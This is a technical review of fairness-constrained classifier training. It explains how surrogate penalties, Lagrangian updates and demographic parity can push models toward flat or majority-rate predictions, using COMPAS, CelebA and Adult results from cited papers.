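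The covariance constraint removed nearly all of the gap in average outputs but less than a fifth of the gap in positive rates. SearchFair, Lohaus and colleagues' own method, uses a binary search to find the penalty weight at which the gap in positive rates is zero. Its classifier is almost perfectly fair by demographic parity, even though its average outputs differ nearly as much as those of the unconstrained model. Zafar and colleagues had written that equal positive rates imply a covariance near zero, given enough data, but this is not true in general. The table also shows that fairness does not require constant predictions on this task, since a nearly fair classifier has an error rate 29 points lower than the constant classifier's.

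Flexible models make the mismatch worse. Lohaus and colleagues report that such models can satisfy a linear surrogate by changing their outputs for a few selected people, which hardly affects the real gap. Formal guarantees don't necessarily help either. One earlier method places the real gap between an upper and a lower surrogate and limits both. On a small artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no classifier could satisfy both limits at once unless the permitted gap was above 1.13, which is more than the largest possible real gap of 1.

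*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces much of the mismatch to people far from the decision boundary. Raw outputs of 0.1 and 10 lead to the same decision, but the second counts a hundred times as much in an average. Unbounded surrogates therefore depend heavily on a few extreme cases and vary more between samples. The paper's bounded surrogate generally produced fairer and more stable classifiers on three datasets, with similar accuracy.

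### How one person can ruin a classifier

Bendekgey and Sudderth show that a single outlier can make an unbounded surrogate fail badly. On artificial data with two features, an ordinary logistic regression was 89% accurate, with a demographic parity gap of 0.33. Adding a penalty on the difference in average outputs reduced the gap to 0.03 and accuracy to 74%. They then added one person to the disadvantaged group, with a positive label and a value of 1,000 on both features. The ordinary classifier didn't change, because it already classified this person correctly. The penalized classifier's accuracy fell from 74% to 53%, while its gap stayed at 0.03.

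The outlier has this effect because a tiny change in the model's parameters changes that person's raw output enormously. In a group of 200, raising one person's output by 1,000 adds 5 to the group's average. The penalty in this experiment used the signed difference between the groups (advantaged minus disadvantaged), so it could become hugely negative and outweigh the ordinary loss.

Outliers aren't necessary. Bendekgey and Sudderth prove that when the penalty weight λ is above a critical value, training can keep lowering its objective indefinitely by changing a single parameter. As an invented example, suppose 5% of the advantaged group and 1% of the other group have some yes-or-no feature, and 1% of all people have the feature and are truly positive. As the feature's coefficient falls, each further unit of decrease eventually adds about 1 to the log loss of every truly positive person with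 the feature, which adds 0.01 to the average loss. It also reduces the difference between the groups' average outputs by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, which reduces the penalty by 0.04λ. If λ is above 0.01/0.04 = 0.25, every further decrease lowers the objective, and the model ends up predicting "no" for everyone who has the feature.

On Adult, the occupation category for protective services put the critical weight at about 0.066. Above that weight, the log loss became much worse, but the damage was hard to see in the accuracy because only 4% of people are in that category. A deep network is more vulnerable than a logistic regression because it learns its own features and can learn one with a very low critical weight. When Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network from scratch on CelebA photographs, the linear surrogate broke down almost immediately, and the average log-likelihood was about 1,000 times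 worse than with other surrogates. On COMPAS, a different surrogate, which counts only positive raw outputs, broke down.

Runaway outputs produce scores very close to 0 or 1, while shrinkage bunches scores around the mean. Runaway outputs can still give everyone with a particular feature the same label, so someone who checks only the labels could mistake this failure for shrinkage.

A bounded surrogate such as the sigmoid prevents runaway outputs but not shrinkage, because shrinking the predictions still reduces the gap in average scores that the surrogate measures. If the surrogate were closer in shape to a yes-or-no decision, shrinking would lower the penalty less, but the gradients would be smaller for people far from the threshold.

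One of Bendekgey and Sudderth's own surrogates can favour flat scores even when there is no gap between groups. This surrogate is always at least as large as the real gap, so a low value guarantees fairness. But suppose that in each group half the people score 0.88 and half score 0.12. The surrogate is 2.25, even though the groups are identical. If everyone scores 0.5, it is 1. Models trained with this surrogate had poorer likelihoods than those trained with a looser alternative, and Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that the penalty on confident outputs is the reason.

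### Why constrained training can keep swinging

The Lagrangian method, which adjusts λ during training to keep the gap within a limit, can overshoot. By the time the gap falls to the limit, λ may already be too high, so the gap keeps falling. The method then lowers λ, which may be too low by the time the gap rises back to the limit, so the gap exceeds it again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) notes that Platt and Barr described such oscillations in 1988 and found that their frequency depends on how fast λ changes.

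In a convex problem, where any mixture of two solutions is at least as good as the two are on average, there is normally a point where both the model and λ can stop changing. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so such a point may not exist. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives a small example in which the possible solutions form a rectangle. For any fixed λ, the best solution is a corner of the rectangle, but every corner violates the constraints, and the solution that training should find is elsewhere.

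Adjusting the weight of a fairness penalty, λ, during training can make a network alternate between accurate and flat predictions. Suppose the network can reach two states, an accurate one with 30% error and a gap of 0.20 between groups, and a flat one with 45% error and no gap. If the training loss is the error plus λ times the gap, the accurate state has the lower loss when 0.30 + 0.20λ is less than 0.45, or when λ is below 0.75. If the permitted gap is 0.05, λ rises while the network is in the accurate state. Once λ passes 0.75, the network's predictions flatten. The gap is then below the limit, so λ falls and the network returns to the accurate state. Whether the final model is useful depends on when training stops.

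Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints with Applications to Fairness*, observed swings of this kind on COMPAS with a network of only ten hidden units. They required the true positive rates for Black, white, male and female defendants to each be at most five points above the overall rate. Both the error and the constraint violation rose and fell throughout training, which they took as a sign that there may be no stable point for training to settle at. In one version of the method, the final model exceeded the limit by 12.8 points on the training data, compared with 11.5 points for a model trained without the constraint.

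On a dataset about who signs up for a bank product, the last model from the same version was also a constant classifier, which always predicted the more common label. Its test error was 11.4%, compared with 9.4% for unconstrained training, so it would have been hard to tell from accuracy alone that the model was constant. The best model saved during training met the same demographic parity limit with an error of 9.6%.

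### Drawing a model at random

With randomization over several saved models, training doesn't have to settle on a single one. In the two-state example, a classifier could use the accurate network for a randomly chosen quarter of its decisions and the flat one for the rest. Its average gap would be exactly 0.05 and its error about 41%. At λ = 0.75 both networks have the same total, so shifting the mix toward either one would not lower it.

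In practice, the software saves models throughout training and picks one at random for each new case. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan prove that a random mix of at most m + 1 models is enough for m constraints, so the four COMPAS constraints need no more than five models. They also use surrogates only to update the model's parameters, because that step requires a slope. Updating λ only requires knowing whether the real gap is above the limit. If λ responds to the real gap, it keeps rising as long as decisions are unfair, even if the surrogate constraint is already satisfied.

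The COMPAS experiment compared several versions. In the table, the violation is how many points the worst group is over the five-point allowance on test data.

| | Test error | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 31.1% | 10.8 |
| Surrogate also sets λ: last model | 32.3% | 10.0 |
| Surrogate also sets λ: random mix | 36.8% | 2.8 |
| Real rates set λ: last model | 31.6% | 4.8 |
| Real rates set λ: best single model | 31.3% | 3.6 |
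| Real rates set λ: random mix | 31.7% | 1.1 |
| Simpler variant with real rates: best single model | 31.0% | none |

Using the real rates to set λ made more difference than randomizing. The random mix lost more than five points of accuracy with the surrogate in both roles, but less than one with real rates. The simpler variant found a single model that met the limit without losing accuracy, although with 1,225 test cases, differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance. Across seven datasets, Cotter and colleagues found that the best saved model often did as well as the random mix, and they recommend it over the last model.

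Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, give a guarantee for very wide two-layer networks. If each decision uses a model drawn at random from the whole course of training, the constraints nearly hold on average, and the expected loss is close to that of the best model that satisfies the *surrogate* constraints. The error shrinks as the network gets wider and training gets longer, but some violation can remain if λ is capped. If the surrogate is so strict that only flat models satisfy it, a flat model can meet this guarantee.

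Random mixes also have practical drawbacks. Cotter and colleagues note that they take more memory, are harder to test and debug, and may feel less fair to the people they classify. Two defendants with identical records could receive different labels because of the random draw. The limit on the gap holds only on average over the mix, and one of the models may be a constant classifier. In the two-state example, three quarters of all decisions come from a network that gives everyone the same answer.

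Another option is to damp the swings, which produces a single model. The usual update for λ adds up past violations, so it reacts late. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) uses a method from control engineering that also responds to the current violation, and reports more stable training in several experiments, including some on fairness.

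## Why do parity-trained predictions move toward the majority group's rate?

Demographic parity requires groups to have the same positive rate but doesn't specify what that rate should be. A classifier could raise one group's rate, lower the other's, or do both. *On the Inductive Biases of Demographic Parity-based Fair Learning Algorithms* (Lei, Gohari and Farnia, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the most accurate choice is to keep the rate of the group that makes up more than half the data and move every other group to it. The minority's predictions can stay varied if the majority's rate is moderate, but they become almost uniform if it is close to 0% or 100%.

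### The cheapest common rate

Suppose 800 of 1,000 people belong to group A, where 54% are truly positive, and 200 belong to group B, where 25% are. Suppose the features determine every label, so a perfect classifier exists. Moving a group's positive rate ten points away from its base rate means mislabelling at least 10% of the group. The table shows the fewest possible errors for four positive rates shared by both groups.

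| Common positive rate | Errors in A | Errors in B | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% (A's base rate) | 0 | 58 | 5.8 points |
| 48.2% (overall base rate) | 46 | 46 | 9.3 points |
| 39.5% (halfway) | 116 | 29 | 14.5 points |
| 25% (B's base rate) | 232 | 0 | 23.2 points |

For a common rate r, the error is 0.8 × |r − 0.54| + 0.2 × |r − 0.25|. The *weighted median* of the two base rates minimizes this sum. It is the base rate of the middle person when all 1,000 people are lined up in order of their group's base rate. If one group has more than half the people, the middle person always belongs to it, however extreme its base rate is. All the errors then occur in the minority group, and in this example they affect 29% of its members.

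With three or more groups there may be no majority, and the largest group doesn't always set the rate. If three groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the people and have base rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, respectively, the weighted median is 40%, the base rate of the second-largest group.

### The theorem

Lei and colleagues' first theorem also covers approximate parity. Let the majority's share of the data be 1/2 + δ, and let ε be the limit on their measure of unfairness, which for two groups and a yes-or-no label is twice the gap in positive rates. For the most accurate classifier within the limit, the positive rate in every group satisfies

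|positive rate − majority's base rate| ≤ (1/2 + 1/(4δ)) × ε

Their corollary is the case ε = 0, where every group gets exactly the majority's base rate.

The proof extends the table's argument to allow some unfairness. If the overall positive rate is a distance d from the majority's base rate, the majority adds at least (1/2 + δ) × d to the total error, while the other groups reduce it by at most (1/2 − δ) × d. The net increase is at least 2δd. The permitted unfairness can offset at most ε/2 of that increase, so d is at most ε/(4δ). Each group's rate can differ from the overall rate by at most ε/2, which gives the other term in the bound.

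With an 80/20 split, δ is 0.3 and ε is multiplied by 4/3. If the permitted gap is three percentage points, ε is 0.06 and every group's rate is within eight points of the majority's base rate. With a 51/49 split, ε is multiplied by 25.5, and the same permitted gap gives a bound above 1, which adds no constraint because two rates can't differ by more than 1.

Many fairness methods penalize some other measure of dependence between predictions and groups. Lei and colleagues' second theorem covers mutual information, maximal correlation and a chi-squared measure. At exact parity the result is the same. Otherwise it is weaker, because it bounds only the average distance across groups, and for small limits on dependence that bound grows with the square root of the limit. With an 80/20 split and a limit of 0.01 on the chi-squared measure, the average distance is at most 13 points, so the minority's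 rate could still be 67 points from the majority's.

### What if the features don't determine the label?

The theorem assumes that the features and group membership together determine the label, that the classifier can use both, and that training minimizes the number of errors. The first assumption is false on COMPAS, where even good models are right only about two thirds of the time.

Lei and colleagues' third theorem drops it, but only by measuring loss as the distance between predicted and true probabilities and by adding a condition that is hard to meet. Learning someone's features must change the chance of a positive label by the same factor in every group, and likewise for a negative label. Suppose a feature multiplies the chance of a positive label by 1.2, from 54% to 64.8% in A and from 25% to 30% in B. The chance of a negative label is then multiplied by 0.77 in A but 0.93 in B,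 so the condition fails. When labels are yes-or-no and base rates differ, the condition holds for feature values that occur in both groups only if knowing those values doesn't help predict the label once the group is known. A fourth theorem allows small departures from the condition. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check either condition on their datasets because the datasets have too many features.

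A different result gives a better account of noisy labels. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, showed that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity uses a separate threshold for each group. For a group with share p of the population, the threshold is

1/2 + t/(2p) in the group with the higher positive rate, and 1/2 − t/(2p) in the other

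where t is whatever number brings the gap within the limit. With an 80/20 split and t = 0.08, the majority's threshold rises from 0.50 to 0.55 while the minority's falls to 0.30. The minority's threshold moves four times as far because changing the labels of 1% of the minority affects a quarter as many people as changing 1% of the majority. It is therefore worth making less likely guesses in the smaller group.

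*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processysing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) gives similar formulas for equal opportunity, where the shift depends on how many true positives each group has. Lei and colleagues' results don't extend to equalized odds, which a perfect classifier satisfies without moving either group's rate.

A group whose threshold shifts more can still have a smaller change in its positive rate, because the change also depends on how many people have scores near the threshold. Suppose the features of the same two groups reveal only group membership. An ordinary classifier predicts yes for everyone in A and no for everyone in B, and is right 58.2% of the time. Under parity, predicting no for everyone is right 51.8% of the time, and predicting yes for everyone is right 48.2% of the time. The best fair classifier therefore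 predicts no for everyone, which moves the majority to the minority's rate. Changing the majority's predictions loses little accuracy because its members' 54% chance of a yes is so close to one half.

The result also depends on how training measures error. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) covers squared error, for which the best fair predictions follow a barycenter, a kind of average of the groups' prediction distributions weighted by group size. In the example, the common average would be 48.2%, not 54%. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) shows that a barycenter problem also gives the lowest possible error rate for noisy labels and any number of groups. Neural networks usually train on log loss, which none of these results covers exactly, so experiments are needed to tell whether their predictions move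 to the majority's rate or to an average.

### COMPAS: equal rates without collapse

Lei and colleagues resampled COMPAS so that 20% of defendants were white and the rest non-white, with 2,500 defendants for training and 750 for testing. In ProPublica's two-year file, about a third are white. They also resampled the census dataset Adult to 80% men and 20% women, where the label is an income above $50,000. The parity method in this table penalizes a smoothed estimate of the gap between the groups' positive rates. The negative rate is the share of a group that the network labels negative, which on COMPAS means the share predicted not to be rearrested.

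| | Accuracy | Negative rate, majority | Negative rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary training | 68.0% | 46.0% | 74.7% |
| COMPAS, parity training | 66.8% | 46.3% | 49.0% |
| COMPAS, parity training with reweighting | 66.0% | 61.6% | 62.5% |
| Adult, ordinary training | 85.1% | 74.0% | 92.3% |
| Adult, parity training | 83.2% | 75.0% | 77.3% |
| Adult, parity training with reweighting | 82.5% | 83.4% | 84.6% |

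Parity training on COMPAS barely changed the share of non-white defendants flagged as likely to be rearrested, but it doubled the share of white defendants flagged, from 25% to 51%. The network now flags about half of each group, so the rates equalized without the predictions collapsing to one label. Its accuracy is 66.8%, whereas flags unrelated to the labels would be right about half the time. However, the results table gives only overall accuracy, which fell by 1.2 points. If that whole loss fell on white defendants, their accuracy dropped by six points.

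That loss is much smaller than the 5.8 points in the worked example, which has almost the same rates. Real labels are noisy, and changing a prediction that was only slightly better than a coin toss barely reduces accuracy.

These figures also provide a rough test of whether parity training moves predictions toward the median or the average. After parity training on COMPAS, the overall negative rate was 46.8%, which is closer to the majority's original rate (46.0%) than to the size-weighted average of the two groups' original rates (51.7%). The paper's table also includes logistic regressions trained with a different parity penalty, and the same was true in all four pairings of dataset and model.

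### CelebA: collapse within the minority

The CelebA experiment swaps the usual roles, using gender as the label and blond hair as the sensitive attribute. Lei and colleagues deliberately selected images so that 80% showed people with blond hair, compared with about 15% in CelebA as a whole. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 5,000 of the selected images.

The network labelled 57.3% of non-blond people female with ordinary training and 98.8% with a penalty on mutual information. If 400 of the 2,000 test images showed non-blond people, the number labelled male fell from about 171 to about 5. The network had stopped distinguishing men from women in this minority group.

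The majority's base rate explains most of this. In CelebA's standard training set, 94% of blond people are women, compared with 52% of the others. If a classifier labels 94% of non-blond people female, it must mislabel at least 42% of them. Its predictions for the majority can be both varied and accurate only to the extent that the majority is mixed, and here it hardly is. The theorem doesn't explain why the rate rose above 94%. The score shrinkage described in the previous section could have contributed, but the paper doesn't report how the scores were spread.

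Lei and colleagues describe overall accuracy as almost unchanged, without giving a number, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the shift. An extra 41.5% of a group that makes up a fifth of the images is 8.3% of all predictions, and most of those changes must be mistakes if the ordinary network was reasonably accurate at recognizing gender. In another of their CelebA experiments, described below, parity training lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 88.8% for the participants whose data resembled the majority's. A loss of several points is therefore more likely than none. Such a loss would still be easy to overlook, because labeling everyone female would be right for about 86% of images in such a sample.

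The collapse to near-uniform predictions depends on the artificial imbalance. At CelebA's natural proportions, non-blond people are the majority, and 52% of them are women. By the theorem, the best fair classifier would call 52% of blond people female. Those predictions would be wrong for at least 42% of blond people, but they would be far from uniform. In the more common task of predicting blond hair with gender as the sensitive attribute, women make up 58% of the training images, and 24% of women are blond. By the theorem, the classifier would call 24% of men blond too, so its predictions would be poor for men but still not uniform.

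### Reweighting the groups

Lei and colleagues' remedy is to stop the majority from counting for so much. Their method, *sensitive attribute-based distributionally robust optimization* (SA-DRO), trains for the worst case over a range of possible group sizes:

minimize over θ: the largest value, over permitted weights q, of q₀L₀(θ) + q₁L₁(θ) + λ × gap(θ)

Here L₀ and L₁ are the two groups' average losses. Like the group DRO used for blond hair, SA-DRO gradually shifts weight toward the group with the higher loss during training. Unlike that method, it starts from the groups' actual shares, limits how far the weights can move from them, defines groups without using the label, and keeps a fairness penalty.

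Reweighting tends to bring the common rate to the midpoint. If A and B had equal weight in the worked example, every common rate between 25% and 54% would give the same weighted error. If training minimizes only the errors per person in whichever group has more, the best common rate is 39.5%, where the two groups are equal on that measure. Compared with using A's rate, a rate of 39.5% prevents 29 errors in B and adds 116 in A.

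The measured loss of accuracy was much smaller, again because real labels are noisy. On COMPAS, the two negative rates ended at about 62%, near the midpoint of the original 46.0% and 74.7%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points compared with parity training alone. On Adult, it fell by 0.7 points. SA-DRO therefore changes which group's rate moves, with a small additional loss of accuracy. Demographic parity does not determine whether the midpoint is fairer than the majority's rate, since both give the groups equal rates.

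*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) notes that SA-DRO also doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay below any particular size, because it uses a penalty instead of a hard constraint.

### When organizations have different majorities

The pull toward the majority causes a practical problem in *federated learning*, where several organizations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. Lei and colleagues split Adult among four clients. Women made up 80% of the first client's data and 20% of the others', so the first client's majority was a minority in the whole network. These are the results for the first client:

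| | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model, no fairness penalty | 82.5% | 0.208 |
| Shared model, parity training | 74.8% | 0.022 |
| Own model, parity training | 79.0% | 0.032 |
| Shared model, SA-DRO | 79.3% | 0.041 |

With parity training, the first client would have done better on its own, so it had little reason to take part. SA-DRO recovered the lost accuracy but nearly doubled the gap. The other three clients lost only 0.3 points. On CelebA, the same comparison gave 65.6% for the shared parity model, 69.0% with SA-DRO and 69.7% for the client's own parity model, so even with SA-DRO the client would have done slightly better on its own.

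*pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger parity penalties again moved negative rates toward the majority's on Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and UTKFace, another set of face photographs. The CelebA task was the more usual one, predicting smiling with gender as the sensitive attribute. This supports the earlier finding across more datasets, but it isn't an independent replication because two of the researchers worked on both studies.

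They also extended the theory to clients that label people by the same rule but have different majorities. Without a fairness requirement, one classifier is best for all of them. Under demographic parity, the best prediction rate for a client's groups to share is its own majority's rate, so no single model can be best for every client. Their method, pFedFair, trains a shared model for accuracy and lets each client make its own copy fair while keeping it close to the original.

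For the client with the unusual majority, the results were:

| | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model, parity training | 81.9% | 0.104 | 63.8% | 0.155 |
| Own model, parity training | 81.9% | 0.037 | 63.0% | 0.045 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 0.031 | 65.4% | 0.051 |

In the 2024 study, joining the shared model lowered accuracy on Adult by more than four points. This time the shared model was at least as accurate for the client as the client's own model, but left a gap about three times as large. The two studies divided the data differently, so a mismatched majority can apparently cause either lower accuracy or less parity. In both studies, letting the client set its own common rate produced a smaller gap than SA-DRO or a shared parity penalty did, except on Adult in 2024, where the shared parity model had the smallest gap and by far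 the lowest accuracy.

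## How often do models collapse in experiments on COMPAS and CelebA?

Papers on fairness training usually report accuracy and fairness gaps averaged over several runs, so readers can't tell how many of the trained models collapsed into giving everyone the same answer. The averages do show that results vary a great deal. One search on CelebA produced many constant classifiers, while several methods closed most of the fairness gap and stayed well above the accuracy of a constant classifier. Some large networks didn't collapse, but they met the fairness requirement only on their training data and were as unfair as before on new cases.

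### Constant classifiers in a search for trade-offs

The most direct report of collapse comes from Dushatskiy, Chebykin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Objective Population Based Training*. They trained networks to predict CelebA's "Attractive" label, with gender as the sensitive attribute and a penalty, weighted from 0 to 10, on the gap in average scores. In an appendix, they mention "many trivial classifiers" among the networks but give no number.

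Their method doesn't fix a penalty weight in advance. It looks for a range of networks, from very accurate to very fair, so that a user can choose among them:

1. Train 32 networks for two passes through the data, each with its own penalty weight and image-processing settings.
2. Rank the networks by accuracy and fairness.
3. Replace each of the eight lowest-ranked networks with a copy of one of the eight highest-ranked, and change the copy's settings slightly.
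4. Repeat until the networks have made 100 passes.

Constant classifiers do well in this ranking. One network *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one, and networks that no other network dominates rank highest. As an invented example, suppose the 32 include a network with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.40, one with 65% and 0.01, and a constant classifier with 51% and 0. The constant classifier is the least accurate, but neither of the others dominates it because their gaps are larger. Another network could dominate it only if its gap were also exactly zero.

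The rule for ordering the undominated networks also favors the constant classifier. To keep the networks varied, the method ranks the most accurate one first, then the one whose accuracy and gap are furthest from it. In the example, the constant classifier is the furthest, so it ranks second and becomes a candidate for copying. This explains how constant classifiers remain in the search, but not how training produces them.

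Dushatskiy and colleagues also tried an accuracy floor, under which any network that didn't beat trivial accuracy ranked below every network that did. The floor reduced the number of constant classifiers but hardly improved the *hypervolume*, the measure they used to judge the search, so they left the floor out of their main experiments. The hypervolume is the area between the trade-off curve and a reference point with poor accuracy and poor fairness. A constant classifier adds only a little to this area, and identical copies of it add nothing more. The hypervolume is therefore a poor measure of how many of the 32 networks are useless, and the floor may have helped more than the small change in hypervolume indicates.

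In another comparison, they ranked the networks by fairness alone. Most of the resulting models were inaccurate, and the hypervolume on CelebA was 15.2, compared with 16.5 for random settings and 16.8 for the full method. A search can favour useless models even when the penalty weight can be zero.

### Methods that close the gap and stay accurate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, penalize the difference between the groups' whole distributions of scores, not just between their averages. If p and q are the two distributions, the penalty is

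−log [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

which is zero when p and q are the same. Zhong and Tandon (2023), in *Learning Fair Classifiers via Min-Max F-divergence Regularization*, use a family of measures called f-divergences for the same purpose. A small second network estimates how far apart the groups' predictions are, the classifier then trains to reduce that estimate along with its ordinary loss, and the two take turns. Both penalties are also zero when everyone gets the same score, so neither of them rules out a collapse.

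In a third method, described in *Fair Bayes-Optimal Classifiers Under Predictive Parity*, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022) train a network in the ordinary way and then choose a separate threshold for each group, so that about the same share of positive predictions is correct in each. The network's scores can't collapse, because it is trained without regard to fairness. Giving everyone the same prediction wouldn't help either, since that fails predictive parity when base rates differ.

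The advantage in the table is accuracy minus trivial accuracy on the same version of the data. The trivial accuracies and the last column are calculated from published counts and results. The gap in the last row is in positive predictive values, and the gaps in the other rows are in demographic parity.

| | Trivial accuracy | Accuracy before and after | Gap before and after, in points | Advantage kept |
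|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS by race, Liu and colleagues | 54.5% | 67.0%, 65.6% | 17.2, 1.8 | 89% |
| COMPAS by gender, Liu and colleagues | 54.5% | 66.9%, 64.3% | 13.2, 1.3 | 79% |
| COMPAS by race, Zhong and Tandon, weight 9 | 54.9% | 68.0%, 60.6% | 12.6, 1.8 | 43% |
| CelebA "Attractive" by gender, Liu and colleagues | 51.3% | 78.1%, 65.1% | 51.7, 1.0 | 51% |
| CelebA "Attractive" by age, Liu and colleagues | 51.3% | 78.1%, 65.3% | 41.7, 1.3 | 52% |
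| CelebA "Attractive" by gender, Zeng and colleagues | 51.3% | 82.6%, 82.5% | 16.9, 7.5 | nearly all |

The networks that Liu and colleagues trained on COMPAS clearly did not collapse. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty removed about nine tenths of the gap and lowered accuracy by one to three points. With race as the sensitive attribute, the AUC was 0.72 or 0.73 with every penalty they tried and without a penalty.

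Zhong and Tandon reached the same small gap by race but lost more than half of the advantage. Their 60.6% is for the largest weight they used, and a smaller one might have given a better balance. Liu and colleagues tuned their weight by cross-validation. The data also differed, with 10 features for 7,214 people in the first study and 405 columns for 6,172 in the second. Even at the largest weight, the network still ranked people within each group, although AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.67 for white defendants and from 0.71 to 0.65 for everyone else. The predicted labels lost much more of their value than the ranking did, as one would expect if the scores had moved relative to the threshold.

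The results on CelebA look worse. Liu and colleagues describe their method's accuracy loss as small, at most about 3% except on COMPAS when the groups are defined by gender, but the CelebA results in their appendix show a loss of 13 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable because the original gap between men and women in the "Attractive" label is so large. Men make up 42% of the images, so closing a 52-point gap means changing at least 0.42 × 0.52, or about 22%, of all the labels. The AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.71. Part of that drop is also unavoidable, because gender helps predict who has the label.

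Zeng and colleagues lost almost no accuracy on the same label, but they tried to equalize positive predictive values, which doesn't require the network to call men attractive as often as women. Their method also left nearly half of the gap in place. On COMPAS, they repeated the experiment 100 times and again found a smaller gap with almost the same accuracy.

Their results don't cover very rare labels, because they excluded 12 of the 39 CelebA attributes that had a base rate below 1% or above 99% for one gender. Their theory also requires that, among the people an ordinary classifier accepts in each group, the share of true positives be at least as high as every group's base rate. Another attribute, "Young", didn't meet this condition. When the condition fails, the most accurate way to achieve predictive parity can be to reject the strongest candidates in one group and accept weaker ones.

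### What averages and areas can hide

The averages in the table could include a few collapsed runs. With a plain penalty on the gap in average scores, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 62.4% on CelebA by gender, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points over ten runs, compared with 0.5 points without a penalty.

These two numbers limit how many of the ten runs can have been constant. If one run had 51.3% accuracy and the other nine about 63.7%, the standard deviation would be 3.9, so one collapse is possible. Two constant runs would raise it to at least 5.6, above the reported figure. For the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, even one constant run would require a standard deviation of at least 4.6, but the reported figure is 3.8, so by this rough calculation none of those ten networks was constant. The same check on COMPAS by race allows one collapse in ten runs with the plain penalty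 and none with the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty.

This rate is low, but it comes from models whose settings the researchers had already tuned. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.000001 to 150, and tuning would probably have eliminated any weight that produced constant classifiers. The population search on CelebA included the whole range of candidates, even the bad ones, which may be why it found many collapses while papers that report one tuned model per method show few.

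Summary scores can hide even more. Zhong and Tandon compare methods by the area under a curve that shows the best accuracy available for each permitted fairness gap. They fill in the curve between trained models with random mixes of those models. A mix has the average of the models' accuracies and at most the average of their gaps. On COMPAS under demographic parity, all six methods score 0.66 or 0.67.

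A constant answer is enough to match that. Take the ordinary network, with 68.0% accuracy and a gap of 0.126, and mix it with "no rearrest" for everyone, which has 54.9% accuracy and no gap. If the curve covers all gaps from 0 to 1, the area is

0.126 × (0.549 + 0.680)/2 + 0.874 × 0.680 = 0.67

On CelebA, mixing some constant answers into an ordinary network's predictions gives 0.73. The f-divergence penalty scored 0.76 and the four other methods scored between 0.73 and 0.75, so most of the methods barely improved on this baseline.

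Zhong and Tandon recognize part of this problem. They add a second score that covers only gaps smaller than the ordinary network's. It separates the methods better on COMPAS, where theirs scores 0.65 and the others score 0.58 to 0.64. But neither score shows how the CelebA network behaved at a penalty weight of 500, the largest they used.

### When the penalty vanishes on the training data

A large network can avoid a fairness penalty without becoming fair or making near-uniform predictions. If it fits every training example perfectly, the gaps between groups in equal opportunity, equalized odds and average loss are all zero on the training data, so the penalty has nothing to reduce. On new cases, the network still makes mistakes, and more of them in some groups than in others.

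Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, tested this on CelebA's blond-hair task by varying the network's width. They used MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow software that penalizes differences between the score distributions of blond women and blond men. Networks at least 11 channels wide could fit the training data perfectly. The table shows the gap in true positive rates on test images, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

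| Width | No penalty | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 39.9 | 37.1 |
| 7 | 47.4 | 40.3 | 43.1 |
| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| 13 | 42.8 | 42.2 | 43.1 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 43.1 | 41.6 |

The penalty helped the two narrowest networks, although most of the gap remained. It had almost no effect on the wide ones. In a wide network, the training loss and the training gap both reached zero after about 20,000 of 48,000 steps, and learning effectively stopped. None of the networks in the table came close to collapsing. Their test errors were between 4.7% and 5.8%, compared with 13.3% for always predicting "not blond".

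Veldanda and colleagues tried two remedies to stop the networks from fitting the training data so closely: ending training early, and *flooding*, which raises the training loss again whenever it drops below a chosen level. They then gave men and women separate thresholds, chosen on validation images to keep the gap within ten points, and measured the remaining error. For the widest network, the error was 5.8% with no penalty, 6.1% with MinDiff alone, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding. Their main CelebA comparison doesn't test early stopping or flooding without MinDiff, so the improvement may owe little to the fairness penalty. For the narrowest network, MinDiff alone raised the error from 5.9% to 6.4%, which weakens the claim that it works well on small models.

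They point out that this argument doesn't extend to demographic parity. Even a network that labels every training image correctly has a demographic parity gap of 22 points on this task, so there is still a large gap for a penalty to reduce.

Cherepanova and colleagues had reported the same kind of overfitting a year earlier, mostly on chest X-rays. Their networks predicted five diagnoses. The gap here is the difference in AUC between men and women, averaged over those diagnoses.

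| | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty on unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Penalty on unequal error rates | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Penalty on unequal positive rates | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

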